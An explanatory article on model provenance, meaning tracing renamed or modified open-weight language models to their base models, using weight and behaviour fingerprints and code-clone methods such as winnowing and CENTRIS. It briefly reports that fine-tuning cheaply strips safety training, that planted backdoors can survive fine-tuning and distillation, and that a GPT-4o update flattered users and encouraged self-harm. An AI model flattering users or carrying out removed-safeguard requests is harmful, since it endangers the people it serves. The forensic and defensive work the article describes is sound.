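# Tracing modified open-weight AI models back to their base models after safeguards are removed

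## Open-weight models, their derivatives and the question of origin

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The best known are language models, which produce text and computer code. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and training code (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). That framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further and publish the result, called a derivative, under a new name. The model it came from is its base model. Many derivatives are useful and harmless, such as a version that handles a regional language better. Others are made so that the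 model no longer refuses harmful requests.

Suppose an investigator is looking into a paid service that writes fraudulent messages to order. The service runs on a model with an unfamiliar name, and the operator doesn't say where it came from. It is much more likely that somebody modified and renamed an open-weight model than that the operator built one from scratch. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The investigator wants to identify the original model, but the new name doesn't help because anyone can rename a file.

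If the operator has published the model's files or the police have seized the server, the investigator can read the parameters directly, which is called weight access. If the model is available only through a website, the investigator is limited to sending prompts and reading the answers, which is called query access.

Researchers call this kind of work model provenance or model forensics. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes it as answering the question "What model is this?" and determining how the model has been modified since release. These two problems overlap when a model's safeguards have been removed, because the removal alters the same weights and answers that an investigator would compare to trace the derivative to its base model. The trace might therefore not survive the removal.

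### Weights, pretraining and refusal

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed scheme for combining them, called the architecture. The architecture arranges simple processing units in layers, and the weights set how strongly each unit acts on the units in the next layer. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion weights, also called parameters. The weights determine what the model does, so anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model without anything further from the developer.

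Most of what the weights encode comes from pretraining. The weights begin as random numbers. The model then works through an immense quantity of text, predicting each next fragment, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Bengio and colleagues say this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Because the weights start out random, two developers who pretrain separately end up with different weights even if they use the same architecture and much the same text.

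A model that has only been pretrained will continue almost any text, including dangerous text. Developers therefore add safety fine-tuning, a further round of training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes one common version, in which human evaluators rate the model's answers and the training shifts the weights towards the answers they rated well. Safety fine-tuning mainly changes which requests the model will answer and often leaves the dangerous information in the weights, which largely explains why others can undo the fine-tuning.

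Developers save a model's weights at intervals, and each saved set is a checkpoint. They often publish one checkpoint from before safety fine-tuning and another from after it, which can make the term "base model" confusing. Bengio and colleagues use it for the product of pretraining alone, but in questions of origin it means whichever earlier model a derivative came from. A derivative without safeguards will usually descend from a checkpoint that had already received safety training, since otherwise there would have been little to remove. A model's lineage is the whole chain of checkpoints it descends from.

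### How people make derivatives

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family relationships among the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. The site's records distinguish four kinds of derivative, which differ in what they do to the weights: fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantizations.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. If the base model's weights are W, the fine-tuned model's weights are W + Δ, where Δ is the change from the extra training. Δ is usually small compared with W because fine-tuning uses little data compared with pretraining.

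An adapter leaves W as it is and stores the change separately in a compact form. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights holds nearly 17 million numbers. A common type of adapter represents the change to that grid as the product of two thin grids, such as 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. The adapter file is unusable without its base model, so its publisher has a practical reason to name the base. But anyone can add the adapter's change to W and publish the resulting model, which then looks like an ordinary fine-tune.

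Merging combines the weights of two or more models that share an architecture. The simplest merge of two models is a weighted average, αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1. Because a merged model has more than one parent, its lineage is not a tree.

Pruning, which is not one of the four recorded categories, deletes weights that contribute little to the model's output, or sometimes whole layers, to make the model smaller and faster.

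Quantization also saves space, by storing each weight at lower precision. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and an 8-bit number only 256, so the conversion rounds every weight, and 0.1234 might become 0.125. This can have little effect on the model's behaviour. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. The evaluators reproduced Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks to check that the rounding had not done significant damage. Because almost every number in the file may differ from the 16-bit original even when the model performs much as before, a tracing method that looked for identical files would miss the connection.

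These operations accumulate over generations. Laufer and colleagues describe the family tree of one IBM language model, which spanned five generations and included 146 derivatives when they took their snapshot. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations came directly from IBM's model. The other 128 derivatives all descended from two of those fine-tunes. Someone who downloads a model from the last generation may know who uploaded it but not that IBM trained the original.

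Much of this activity comes from people who never pretrain a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, describes a new layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage the major base models for end users. The researchers faced a small version of the attribution problem, because a download of a derivative can be credited either to the person who made it or to the developer of the base model. They consider both choices valid and credited the base model in some analyses, which is possible only when the lineage is known.

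Distillation differs from all of these because it doesn't require the original model's weights. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", usually a larger and more capable model, so that the student learns to imitate the teacher's answers. Distillation therefore also works on closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a website or a programming interface. Bengio and colleagues (in the 2026 report) cite cases in which researchers needed as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model to fine-tune a highly capable student. A student may have started as another developer's open-weight model, in which case its weights come from one developer and much of its behaviour from another. People disagree about whether such a student counts as derived from its teacher.

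### The low cost of removing safeguards

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can add protections such as filters on questions and answers, and can close the accounts of users who abuse it. These measures do not apply to a person who has downloaded the weights. Safety training is the only protection contained in the weights themselves. Safeguard removal means any deliberate change to the weights that undoes this training.

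Casper and colleagues estimate that removing a model's safeguards may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even if its developers designed it to withstand thousands of steps of further training. Developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about seven orders of magnitude more. These figures somewhat understate the difficulty of attacking the largest models, which need far more hardware than the small ones on which academics mostly test their defences. Tse and colleagues expect only well-resourced actors to manage the work at the frontier, but they also observe that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and release it again for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models already in circulation that were fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

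CAISI came to a similar view in its assessment of GLM-5.2. The model's refusals held up moderately well against manipulative prompts in its tests, but CAISI added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust those are to prompting.

Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

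If an investigator finds a derivative model that answers every request, that is weak evidence that its maker meant to remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, innocuous data accidentally eroded a model's refusals.

The stakes rise as models become more capable. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on hacking tasks and found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, have since reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 can build complete, working cyber exploits on its own and was released without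 meaningful safeguards.

### Who wants to know a model's origin

The developer of the base model has an interest in tracing derivatives because it loses track of its model after release and may first hear of a particular derivative through an incident. If it could recognise its own model inside the fraud service, it could warn others, study how the safeguards failed and better protect its next release. It could also enforce its licence. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive from a model to its derivatives, sometimes contrary to the original model's terms, so some derivatives probably carry permissions that their makers had no right to give.

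Casper and colleagues note that hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. Hugging Face hosts around two million models, too many to examine by hand. A test of origin would let a platform recognise a banned model re-uploaded under another name, or select for review models closely related to one known to break the rules.

Regulators and police want to know who had duties towards whom. An open-weight model often passes between many parties in several countries, and Casper and colleagues warn that this makes it harder to determine who is accountable for harm. If an authority knew the model's lineage, it could work out at which step the safeguards were lost and who took that step. If it traced many harmful services, it could also see whether they mostly derive from a few base models, which would affect what it asks of developers before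 the next release.

A model's origin affects whom victims can pursue and what they can get removed. Bengio and colleagues report in the 2025 update that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A victim may know only the website where an image appeared. Identifying the model behind the image could lead to the person who altered and distributed that model, and to the places that still host copies.

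Buyers are a less dramatic but probably far more common case. A hospital or bank that licenses an AI product may be getting a fine-tuned version of a quantized copy of another model. Tse and colleagues point out that when many products rest on a few base models, a flaw in one base model spreads to every product built on it, while a correction reaches only the products whose makers choose to adopt it. A buyer who knows the base model can look up its known weaknesses, ask the vendor which of them it has fixed, and check that the licence allows commercial use.

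These parties can tolerate different amounts of error. A platform that screens uploads needs a fast, inexpensive test and can pass doubtful matches to a human reviewer. A court deciding whether a named person is liable needs to know how often the test would match two unrelated models by coincidence. Most people who modify open-weight models have done nothing that warrants investigation, and Bengio and colleagues caution that overly broad monitoring could turn into surveillance of legitimate research.

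## What it means for one model to be derived from another

People can agree on how two models were made and still disagree about whether one derives from the other. Suppose a company starts a new model from random weights and trains it entirely on answers written by another company's model. The new model contains none of the older model's weights but may behave much like it. An engineer who cares about copied weights would call the two models independent, while a lawyer reading the older model's licence might call the new one a derivative.

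### Three technical definitions

Cisco, the US networking company, published a *Model Provenance Constitution* in 2026 because licensors, laboratories and standards bodies were using inconsistent definitions. Its own definition looks only at where a model's trained weights came from, and it treats two models as linked only when a chain of cause and effect runs between their weights. Any of five conditions creates a link:

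- direct descent, in which training starts from an already trained checkpoint;
- indirect descent, meaning distillation from a teacher model;
- mechanical transformation, such as quantization, pruning, merging or a change of file format;
- identity, meaning a byte-for-byte copy;
- transitivity, meaning any combination of the other four.

Cisco also lists eight kinds of resemblance that do not make one model a derivative of another. Two models can share an architecture, a training objective or a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into fragments) and still be independent. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, two sizes of the same Meta model, are independent under this rule because neither inherited weights from the other. Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA are also independent because OpenLLaMA's makers trained it from scratch, although it has the same architecture and tokenizer as Llama 2. Cisco argues that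 a looser rule would extend one developer's licence claims to every model with the same architecture.

A definition based on weights does not easily cover distillation, because a student model need not receive any of its teacher's weights. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Cisco and the model-fingerprinting company VAIL, counts distillation as a link between models only when it is formal. It does not currently count training on synthetic data, meaning text that another model generated, as a link by itself. In the usual sense of the term, a formally distilled student learns to match the probabilities that its teacher assigns to each possible next fragment of text, whereas synthetic data contains only the finished text. Many developers call both practices distillation, so reviewers who apply Cisco's rule could still disagree about whether one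 model is derived from another.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use a narrower criterion: whether two models began training from independent random weights. Let θ₁⁰ and θ₂⁰ be the starting weights, and let A₁ and A₂ stand for everything that happened afterwards, including the choice and order of the training data. The finished models are then

θ₁ = A₁(θ₁⁰) and θ₂ = A₂(θ₂⁰).

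Zhu and colleagues treat the training procedures as fixed and only the starting weights as random. If two models' starting weights, θ₁⁰ and θ₂⁰, are independent, the finished models are independent too, however similar their training data. A student that starts from fresh random weights is therefore independent of its teacher, even if it was trained only on the teacher's outputs. A fine-tune is not independent of its base model, because its starting weights are the base model's finished weights.

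The two definitions also differ on a rarer case, where two training runs begin from identical weights. This can happen when the runs share an architecture and a random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. The runs are not independent by Zhu and colleagues' criterion, but Cisco treats them as unrelated because neither inherited anything from a trained model.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) describe derivation partly by how much computation it requires. A model g derives from a model f if somebody made g by customizing f, through fine-tuning or another technique that typically needs orders of magnitude less computation than training from scratch. Their example is a start-up that downloads a company's model, fine-tunes it and claims to have pretrained it. The techniques they list even include prompt engineering, which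 changes the instructions a model receives but not its weights.

However, no natural cut-off in the amount of training separates a derived model from a new one. Zhu and colleagues tested Llemma, a mathematics model that its makers built by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens (fragments of text), or 37.5% of Llama 2's own training budget. Llemma's weights plainly come from Llama 2, even though making it didn't take orders of magnitude less training than starting again.

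### Where the verdicts differ

Licences set their own definitions, which can be much broader. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which apply to its open-weight Gemma models before Gemma 4, define a derivative as any modification of Gemma or any work based on it. The definition also includes any other model made to perform like Gemma by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs, including by training on synthetic data from Gemma.

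The table applies all four definitions to some hard cases. Several verdicts are inferences from the definitions' wording, because no source covers all the cases.

| Case | Cisco | Zhu and colleagues | Nikolić and colleagues | Google, if the original is Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact re-upload | Linked | Not independent | Derived, at no cost | Still Gemma itself |
| Quantized copy | Linked | Not independent | Derived | Derivative |
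| Merge of two families | Linked to both | Not independent of either | Derived from both | Derivative |
| Pruned model | Linked | Not independent | Derived, if any retraining was cheap | Derivative |
| Student with fresh weights, formal distillation | Linked | Independent | Unclear | Derivative |
| Student with fresh weights, synthetic text only | Not linked | Independent | Unclear | Derivative |
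| Two children of one parent | Not among the five conditions | Not independent | Neither derives from the other | Both are derivatives of Gemma |
| New model with one borrowed layer | Linked | Not independent | Doubtful, if the rest cost as much as pretraining | Probably a derivative |

A model's name doesn't reliably show how its makers distilled it. Zhu and colleagues classed distilgpt2, a small model distilled from OpenAI's GPT-2, as dependent on GPT-2. Their test supported this, returning a value of about 10⁻⁶³, whereas independent pairs produce values scattered between 0 and 1. By their definition, dependence implies that distilgpt2's starting weights came at least partly from GPT-2. An investigator who sees "distilled" in a model's description still has to find out where its starting weights came from.

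Any definition based on chains has trouble with merges and siblings (models fine-tuned from the same base). If a chain can run from one parent down to the merge and back up to the other parent, merging models from two unconnected families makes those families related. If chains can run only from ancestor to descendant, two fine-tunes of the same base model are not linked, although they share most of what they inherited. A workable rule would count a common ancestor as a link, but not a common descendant. Zhu and colleagues' definition already gives that result, because siblings depend on the same starting weights, while the parents of a merge remain independent of each other.

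Control models are supposed to be unrelated to the suspected parent, so that they show how much similarity arises by coincidence. A sibling of the suspected parent can set that baseline too high and hide a real derivative. Nikolić and colleagues warn of this error when a control model derives from the suspected parent, but they name Llama-3.2-3B as a suitable control when Llama-3.2-1B is the suspected parent. Meta reported that it made both models by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues found that the two are not independent of each other.

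A model can inherit only some of its layers from another model. The makers of StripedHyena-Nous-7B, for example, took some of its layers from Mistral-7B, a model by the French company Mistral, and built others separately. Zhu and colleagues compared the two models part by part and inferred that they probably share the layer that converts text fragments into numbers, along with some of the weights that relate fragments to one another. Neither Cisco nor Zhu and colleagues set a minimum share of inherited weights, so both of their definitions classify a model with one borrowed layer the same way as a complete copy. A useful finding would therefore state which parts match, as well as whether one model is derived from the other.

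### Choosing a definition for the purpose

In a licence dispute, the contract defines what counts as a derived model. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) places duties on anyone who distributes Llama, a derivative work, or a product, including another AI model, that contains either. It also requires anyone who trains and distributes a model using Llama's outputs to begin that model's name with "Llama". Whether distillation breaches the licence can depend on the version. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences restrict the use of outputs to train other AI models, but Meta has allowed it since Llama 3.1 if the developer gives the correct attribution.

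Comparing two models' weights can support a licence claim that somebody reused the weights. If a student model started from random weights, the claimant needs evidence about its training data instead.

Cisco requires strong evidence before labeling one model as derived from another. It accepts official documentation that names the parent and the method, direct verification of the checkpoints, or authoritative analysis by a third party. If the evidence is ambiguous, the reviewer must label the pair independent. This standard will miss some real links, which Cisco tolerates because a false accusation does immediate damage.

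That default suits a safety investigation less well, at least at first. An investigator trying to identify the model behind a fraud service needs leads, and a mistaken lead creates some extra work. Zhu and colleagues' criterion is a better starting point. It includes siblings and partial copies as well as fine-tunes, and excludes models that merely learned from similar text. It would also exclude a distilled student model with fresh weights, which is reasonable if the question is whose weights somebody altered to remove the safeguards. An investigator who wants to know where the service's capabilities came from would also have to consider distillation.

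A security recall calls for the widest search. Suppose a company finds a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, in a model it has used as a base for other products. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which deliberately planted backdoors survived fine-tuning, and others in which specially constructed backdoors passed from teacher to student through distillation. These experiments are reason enough to check distilled models too, though they do not show that every flaw spreads in these ways.

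Cisco's list of links is therefore useful for a recall, but its default of treating doubtful pairs as unlinked is not. Cisco expects manual review and forensic analysis to catch the links it misses. In a recall, the search for descendants may be the only such review, so it would be safer to treat doubtful pairs as linked until somebody has tested the possible descendant for the flaw. However, Nikolić and colleagues point out that a false match may lead developers to withdraw a sound model or retrain it from a clean parent.

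### NVIDIA's Nemotron models

NVIDIA, the US chip company, publishes a family of language models called Nemotron, whose members are derived from different base models. Some start from the weights of Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Others start from Meta's Llama, and others from weights that NVIDIA trained itself.

Chang and colleagues use Nemotron to argue against giving a model a single origin. They distinguish six categories of supply-chain information, which are easiest to see in one model, AceReason-Nemotron-7B:

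- Organizational attribution covers who developed, released, licensed or distributed the model. In this case NVIDIA released it.
- Model-weight provenance is the chain of checkpoints and changes behind its weights. NVIDIA trained it from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek that itself has Qwen ancestry.
- Data provenance covers the sources of its training and evaluation data, and what developers did to them.
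- Model-mediated training influence covers other models that generated text, labels, critiques or reward signals for its training.
- Operational control belongs to whoever hosts, updates or retains technical authority over a running copy.
- Behavioural characteristics are similarities that a tester can observe. They may be evidence of ancestry but do not define it.

These categories matter for policy because governments often use the publisher's country as a stand-in for all six. A bank that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers may have no continuing connection to the Chinese developer, while a US publisher's model may be derived from Chinese weights. A model's name doesn't reliably reveal its ancestry. In the study's larger list of Nemotron models, all nine with Llama weights have names beginning with "Llama", in the style Meta's licence prescribes, but only one of the 27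 with Qwen weights has "Qwen" in its name.

Chang and colleagues tested whether Qwen ancestry remains detectable after NVIDIA's further training. They used two methods, each with its own catalogue of mostly open-weight models. Cisco's method combines five measures computed from the weights into a similarity score, and its catalogue held 184 models. VAIL's method compares behaviour across 1,159 models. It runs each model on a fixed input and uses the scores the model gives to possible next tokens to build a linear approximation of how the model turns input into output. The fingerprint is the list of magnitudes of the approximation's eigenvalues, which describe how strongly the approximation stretches or shrinks its input in particular directions.

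The researchers found each Nemotron model's nearest neighbours in the catalogue, 15 with Cisco's method and 100 with VAIL's. In both cases that is a little over 8% of the other models. They then compared Qwen's share of these neighbours with its share of the whole catalogue.

| Documented source of weights | Nemotron models, Cisco | Average Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Nemotron models, VAIL | Average Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL |
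|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% | 27 | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 9 | 11.9% | 10 | 20.4% |
| Llama | 6 | 0.0% | 9 | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the catalogue* | | *12.0%* | | *14.9%* |

Enrichment is the share of Qwen models among a model's neighbours divided by their share of the catalogue, so a value of 1 means they are equally common in both. For the Nemotron models with Qwen weights, enrichment was 1.74 under Cisco's method (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02) and 1.89 under VAIL's (1.53 to 2.24). For all Nemotron models together, it was 1.27 under Cisco's method (0.99 to 1.56, which just includes 1) and 1.46 under VAIL's (1.15 to 1.76). Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen weights, showed no such enrichment under either method.

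Both methods also put the three groups in the order the documentation predicts. To see how easily chance could produce that order, the researchers shuffled the neighbour shares among the groups 100,000 times. Judging by the reported probabilities, no shuffle produced an equally strong ordering with Cisco's method, and only one did with VAIL's.

This is good evidence that a trace of ancestry survives, on average, when another company trains and republishes a model, but much weaker evidence about any single model. With Cisco's method, the Qwen shares of individual models ranged from 7% to 33% both among those with Qwen weights and among those with NVIDIA's own weights. With VAIL's method, at least one model with Qwen weights had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours. Part of the reason may be that a Nemotron model's closest relatives are often other Nemotron models, which count as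 NVIDIA's even when their weights came from Qwen.

The methods disagree most about the models with NVIDIA's own weights. Cisco's measure places them no closer to Qwen than the catalogue average, but VAIL's places them noticeably closer. NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to generate training data, so its models may have picked up some of Qwen's behaviour without any of its weights, which would fit the distinction between synthetic data and weight ancestry. Chang and colleagues caution that they cannot rule out differences between the catalogues, differences between the fingerprints or sampling variation as the cause.

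They state other limits. Both catalogues are curated, so the enrichment figures describe those catalogues, not open-weight models in general. Several Nemotron models are close variants of one another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals suggest. The groups are based on public documentation that could be incomplete or wrong, and the Google and Meta models may have undisclosed connections to Qwen. Another limit is that Cisco and VAIL were evaluating their own methods.

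### Four claims that need different evidence

Suppose the police seize the server behind the fraud service and a test reports a match with a known open-weight model. Someone might draw any of four conclusions from it:

1. The two models are related.
2. The service's model descends from the known model.
3. A particular checkpoint is its direct parent.
4. A particular person made the change.

Most comparison tools test only whether two models are related. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes Cisco's tool as determining whether two models share a common origin, which could be true of two siblings, neither derived from the other. A match may not establish even a common origin. According to the documentation for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, the tool reports a confirmed match when two models' architecture records agree closely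 enough, and in that case the weights do not affect the score. Two models that different teams trained from scratch on the same architecture could therefore match, although Cisco's Constitution would call them independent. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the weight-based score.

Descent also has a direction, from parent to child. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish a parent and child from two models with a common ancestor. The match on the seized server might therefore mean that the service's model came from the known model, that the known model came from an earlier version of the service's model, or that both came from a third model. Release dates, documentation and some technical methods designed for the purpose can help settle the direction.

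A model's direct parent is harder to establish because the model also resembles its grandparents. AceReason-Nemotron-7B descends from Qwen, but its direct parent is DeepSeek's model. An investigator who traced it only to Qwen would miss DeepSeek's part. If a model's safeguards were removed, the missed step might be the one where it stopped refusing. Finding that step would require testing the intermediate checkpoint, which may be private or deleted.

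The weights do not identify the person who changed them. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, is not independent of Llama 2-70B, but that does not show who leaked it. In the fraud case, one person may have removed the safeguards, another may have uploaded the result and a third may have rented the server. To tell them apart, the police would need evidence from outside the model, such as account records, payment records or files on the computer used for training.

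## How software tools trace reused code

Programmers had to trace copied code long before anyone published open-weight models. Most programs contain third-party components, and a company that doesn't know which ones it ships can't tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects its product or whether it is complying with the components' licences. Identifying these components is called software composition analysis. Several of its methods and mistakes have counterparts in tracing models.

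### Declared components and matched code

Composition tools work in two ways, which *Drop the Golden Apples* (2025) describes as reading bills of materials and matching code clones.

The first approach relies on a project's own records. In many programming languages, developers list the name and version of each component they use in a file called a manifest, and a package manager then downloads the components. A composition tool can read the manifest and produce a software bill of materials, a standardised list of the components and their licences. The second approach compares the code itself, rather than the records, with a database of known components.

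Tools that trace reused code by reading records often give different results. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an experiment by Imtiaz and colleagues, who ran nine tools on the same application and got between 17 and 332 vulnerable components. The tools used different rules for detecting components and different sources of security warnings. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) tested tools on Python projects and found them moderately accurate at detecting packages but poor at filling in details such as the supplier and the licence, which matter most in a dispute over who is responsible for a component.

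Records also omit any component that nobody declared. C and C++, two of the most widely used languages, have no standard dependency list, and their programmers often copy source files into a project. The investigator of the fraud service has a similar problem, because whoever renamed the model had no reason to record where it came from. In both cases, the investigator has to compare the contents of the code or model with those of known originals.

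### Four types of code clone

A code clone is a piece of code copied from another, exactly or with changes. Researchers usually sort clones into four types by how far the copy differs from the original. Suppose the original calculates the cost of an order:

```
total = price * quantity
return total + shipping
```

A type 1 clone is identical except for spacing, layout and comments:

```
total = price*quantity    # cost of the goods
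return total + shipping
```

A type 2 clone also has different names or fixed values, but the same structure:

```
t = p * n
return t + s
```

In a type 3 clone, somebody has added, removed or edited some of the code:

```
total = price * quantity * (1 - discount)
return total + shipping
```

A type 4 clone does the same job with different code:

```
basket = [shipping] + [price] * quantity
return sum(basket)
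```

The last version builds a list containing the shipping charge and one price for each item, then adds them up. It gives the same answer as the original for any whole number of items, but hardly any of its text matches. It is also poor evidence of copying, since a programmer who had never seen the original could easily have written it.

### Winnowing

The simplest way to find a copied file is to compare checksums, short numbers computed from a file's whole contents. This works only for exact copies. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) presents a method that also finds partial copies. The researchers used it in MOSS, a widely used service for detecting plagiarism in programming assignments.

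The method uses a hash function, which turns any piece of text into a number. The same text always gives the same number, and different texts almost always give different ones. It has four steps:

1. Remove differences that don't matter, such as spaces, punctuation and capital letters. In program code, replace every variable name with the same symbol.
2. Hash every run of k consecutive characters. The runs overlap, so a text of n characters has n − k + 1 of them.
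3. Slide a window along the list of hashes so that it always covers w of them.
4. Keep the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost of the smallest if there is a tie.

Schleimer and colleagues call the kept hashes the document's fingerprints. They illustrate the method with the text "A do run run run, a do run run", which becomes adorunrunrunadorunrun after the first step. With k = 5, its 21 letters contain 17 runs, starting with adoru, dorun and orunr. Suppose the hashes are:

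81, 63, 45, 12, 94, 58, 12, 94, 5, 86, 70, 31, 81, 63, 45, 12, 94

With w = 4 there are 14 windows. The first covers 81, 63, 45 and 12, so the method keeps 12, the smallest. The next two windows contain the same 12 and add nothing. The fourth covers 12, 94, 58 and 12. The two 12s tie, so the method keeps the one on the right.

| Windows | Hash kept | Run it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 12 | runru, the 4th run |
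| 4 and 5 | 12 | runru, the 7th run |
| 6 to 9 | 5 | nruna, the 9th run |
| 10 to 12 | 31 | nador, the 12th run |
| 13 and 14 | 12 | runru, the 16th run |

The method needs to store only five of the 17 hashes. The sequence "adorunrun" occurs at the beginning and end of the text, and the method kept the hash of its fourth run both times. If the two occurrences had been in different documents, that shared hash would have linked the documents.

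This is not luck. A stretch of t characters contains t − k + 1 runs of length k. If two documents share a stretch of at least w + k − 1 characters, the stretch therefore contains at least

(w + k − 1) − k + 1 = w

consecutive hashes, enough to fill a whole window in each document. The two windows hold the same numbers in the same order. Because the choice depends only on the numbers inside the window, the method keeps the same hash in both documents. In the example, w + k − 1 is 8, and the repeated sequence has nine letters.

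Simpler rules for choosing hashes lack this guarantee. If a tool kept every tenth hash, adding one character to the start of a copied file would shift all the positions, and the copy might share no kept hashes with the original. Keeping every hash divisible by some number p avoids that problem but can leave long gaps between kept hashes. When Schleimer and colleagues tried this with p = 50 on 500,000 web pages, one stretch of more than 29,900 characters had no kept hash.

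Winnowing also needs little storage. When the window of w hashes moves one place, its old and new positions together cover w + 1 hashes. The method keeps a new hash only if the smallest of these has just left or just entered the window, which for random hashes has a probability of 2/(w + 1). With k = 50 and w = 100, the method should therefore keep 1.98% of the hashes, and on the web pages it kept 1.99%. A database can thus detect every shared stretch of 149 characters while storing about one hash in fifty.

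Winnowing handles the first three types of clone to different degrees. The clean-up step removes the differences in type 1 clones and the changed names in type 2 clones. In a type 3 clone, changing one character affects at most k hashes, so the unchanged code on either side still matches if it is long enough. If the edits leave no unbroken stretch of w + k − 1 characters, winnowing no longer guarantees a match. It misses type 4 clones because they needn't share any text.

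### Components that were copied in part and changed

A shared stretch of code doesn't by itself identify the component it came from. *CENTRIS* (Woo, Park and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for C and C++ programs whose developers copied only part of a component and then altered it. Of the reused components that CENTRIS detected, 95% differed in some way from the original.

CENTRIS compares functions, the named blocks into which programmers divide their code. It strips out comments and spacing, then computes a locality-sensitive hash of each function. Unlike an ordinary hash, this hash changes only a little after a small edit, so the distance between two hashes indicates how much the functions differ. CENTRIS treats a distance of 0 as an identical function, a distance of up to 30 as a modified copy, and anything greater as a different function.

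The CENTRIS database covers 229,326 versions of 10,241 popular projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, with about 80 billion lines of code in total. Most of a project's functions stay the same from one version to the next, so CENTRIS stores each distinct function once and records which versions contain it. This lets it check a program of a million lines in under a minute.

Scoring a match by the share of a component's functions that appear in the program under investigation can produce false matches, because components contain other components. ArangoDB, a database program, and Ripple, a cryptocurrency project, both reuse code from a storage component called RocksDB, so they have many functions in common although neither took anything from the other. DéjàVu, an earlier clone detector, wrongly listed Ripple as a component of ArangoDB.

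CENTRIS avoids this error by discounting code that a component itself borrowed. For each component S, it looks for functions that S shares with another project X and that appeared in X no later than in S, judging by release dates. If these functions make up at least 10% of X, CENTRIS removes everything in X from S. Whatever remains after it has checked all the projects is S's own code, S_A. If T is the set of functions in the program under investigation, the score is

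Φ(T, S) = |T ∩ S_A| / |S_A|,

the share of the component's own functions that appear in the program. CENTRIS reports the component if the score is at least 0.1.

Excluding borrowed code can also strengthen a genuine match. ArangoDB uses only 3.6% of the code in a component called Velocypack, but Velocypack includes a copy of GoogleTest, a testing tool. When CENTRIS excluded the GoogleTest code, the share rose to 12%, above the threshold for a match.

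To measure accuracy, Woo and colleagues searched every project in the database for components from the others. CENTRIS reported 14,997 components, of which 13,576 were correct, a precision of 91%. They estimated recall, the share of real components that the tool finds, at 94%, which is probably too high. Nobody has a complete list of what these projects contain, so the researchers counted a component as missed only if CENTRIS found it when they lowered the threshold to zero. This excluded components absent from the database.

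In a smaller comparison on four projects that reuse a lot of code, CENTRIS with discounting correctly identified 87 components and made 5 false reports. With discounting switched off, it identified the same 87 but made 1,706 false reports, and its precision fell from 95% to 5%.

The 10% threshold is also important because unrelated projects often share a few common routines, which CENTRIS would otherwise report. At a threshold of zero, it made 358,696 reports in the main experiment. Raising the threshold to 10% removed 96% of them, but also removed 861 of the 8,927 components that automatic checks had confirmed.

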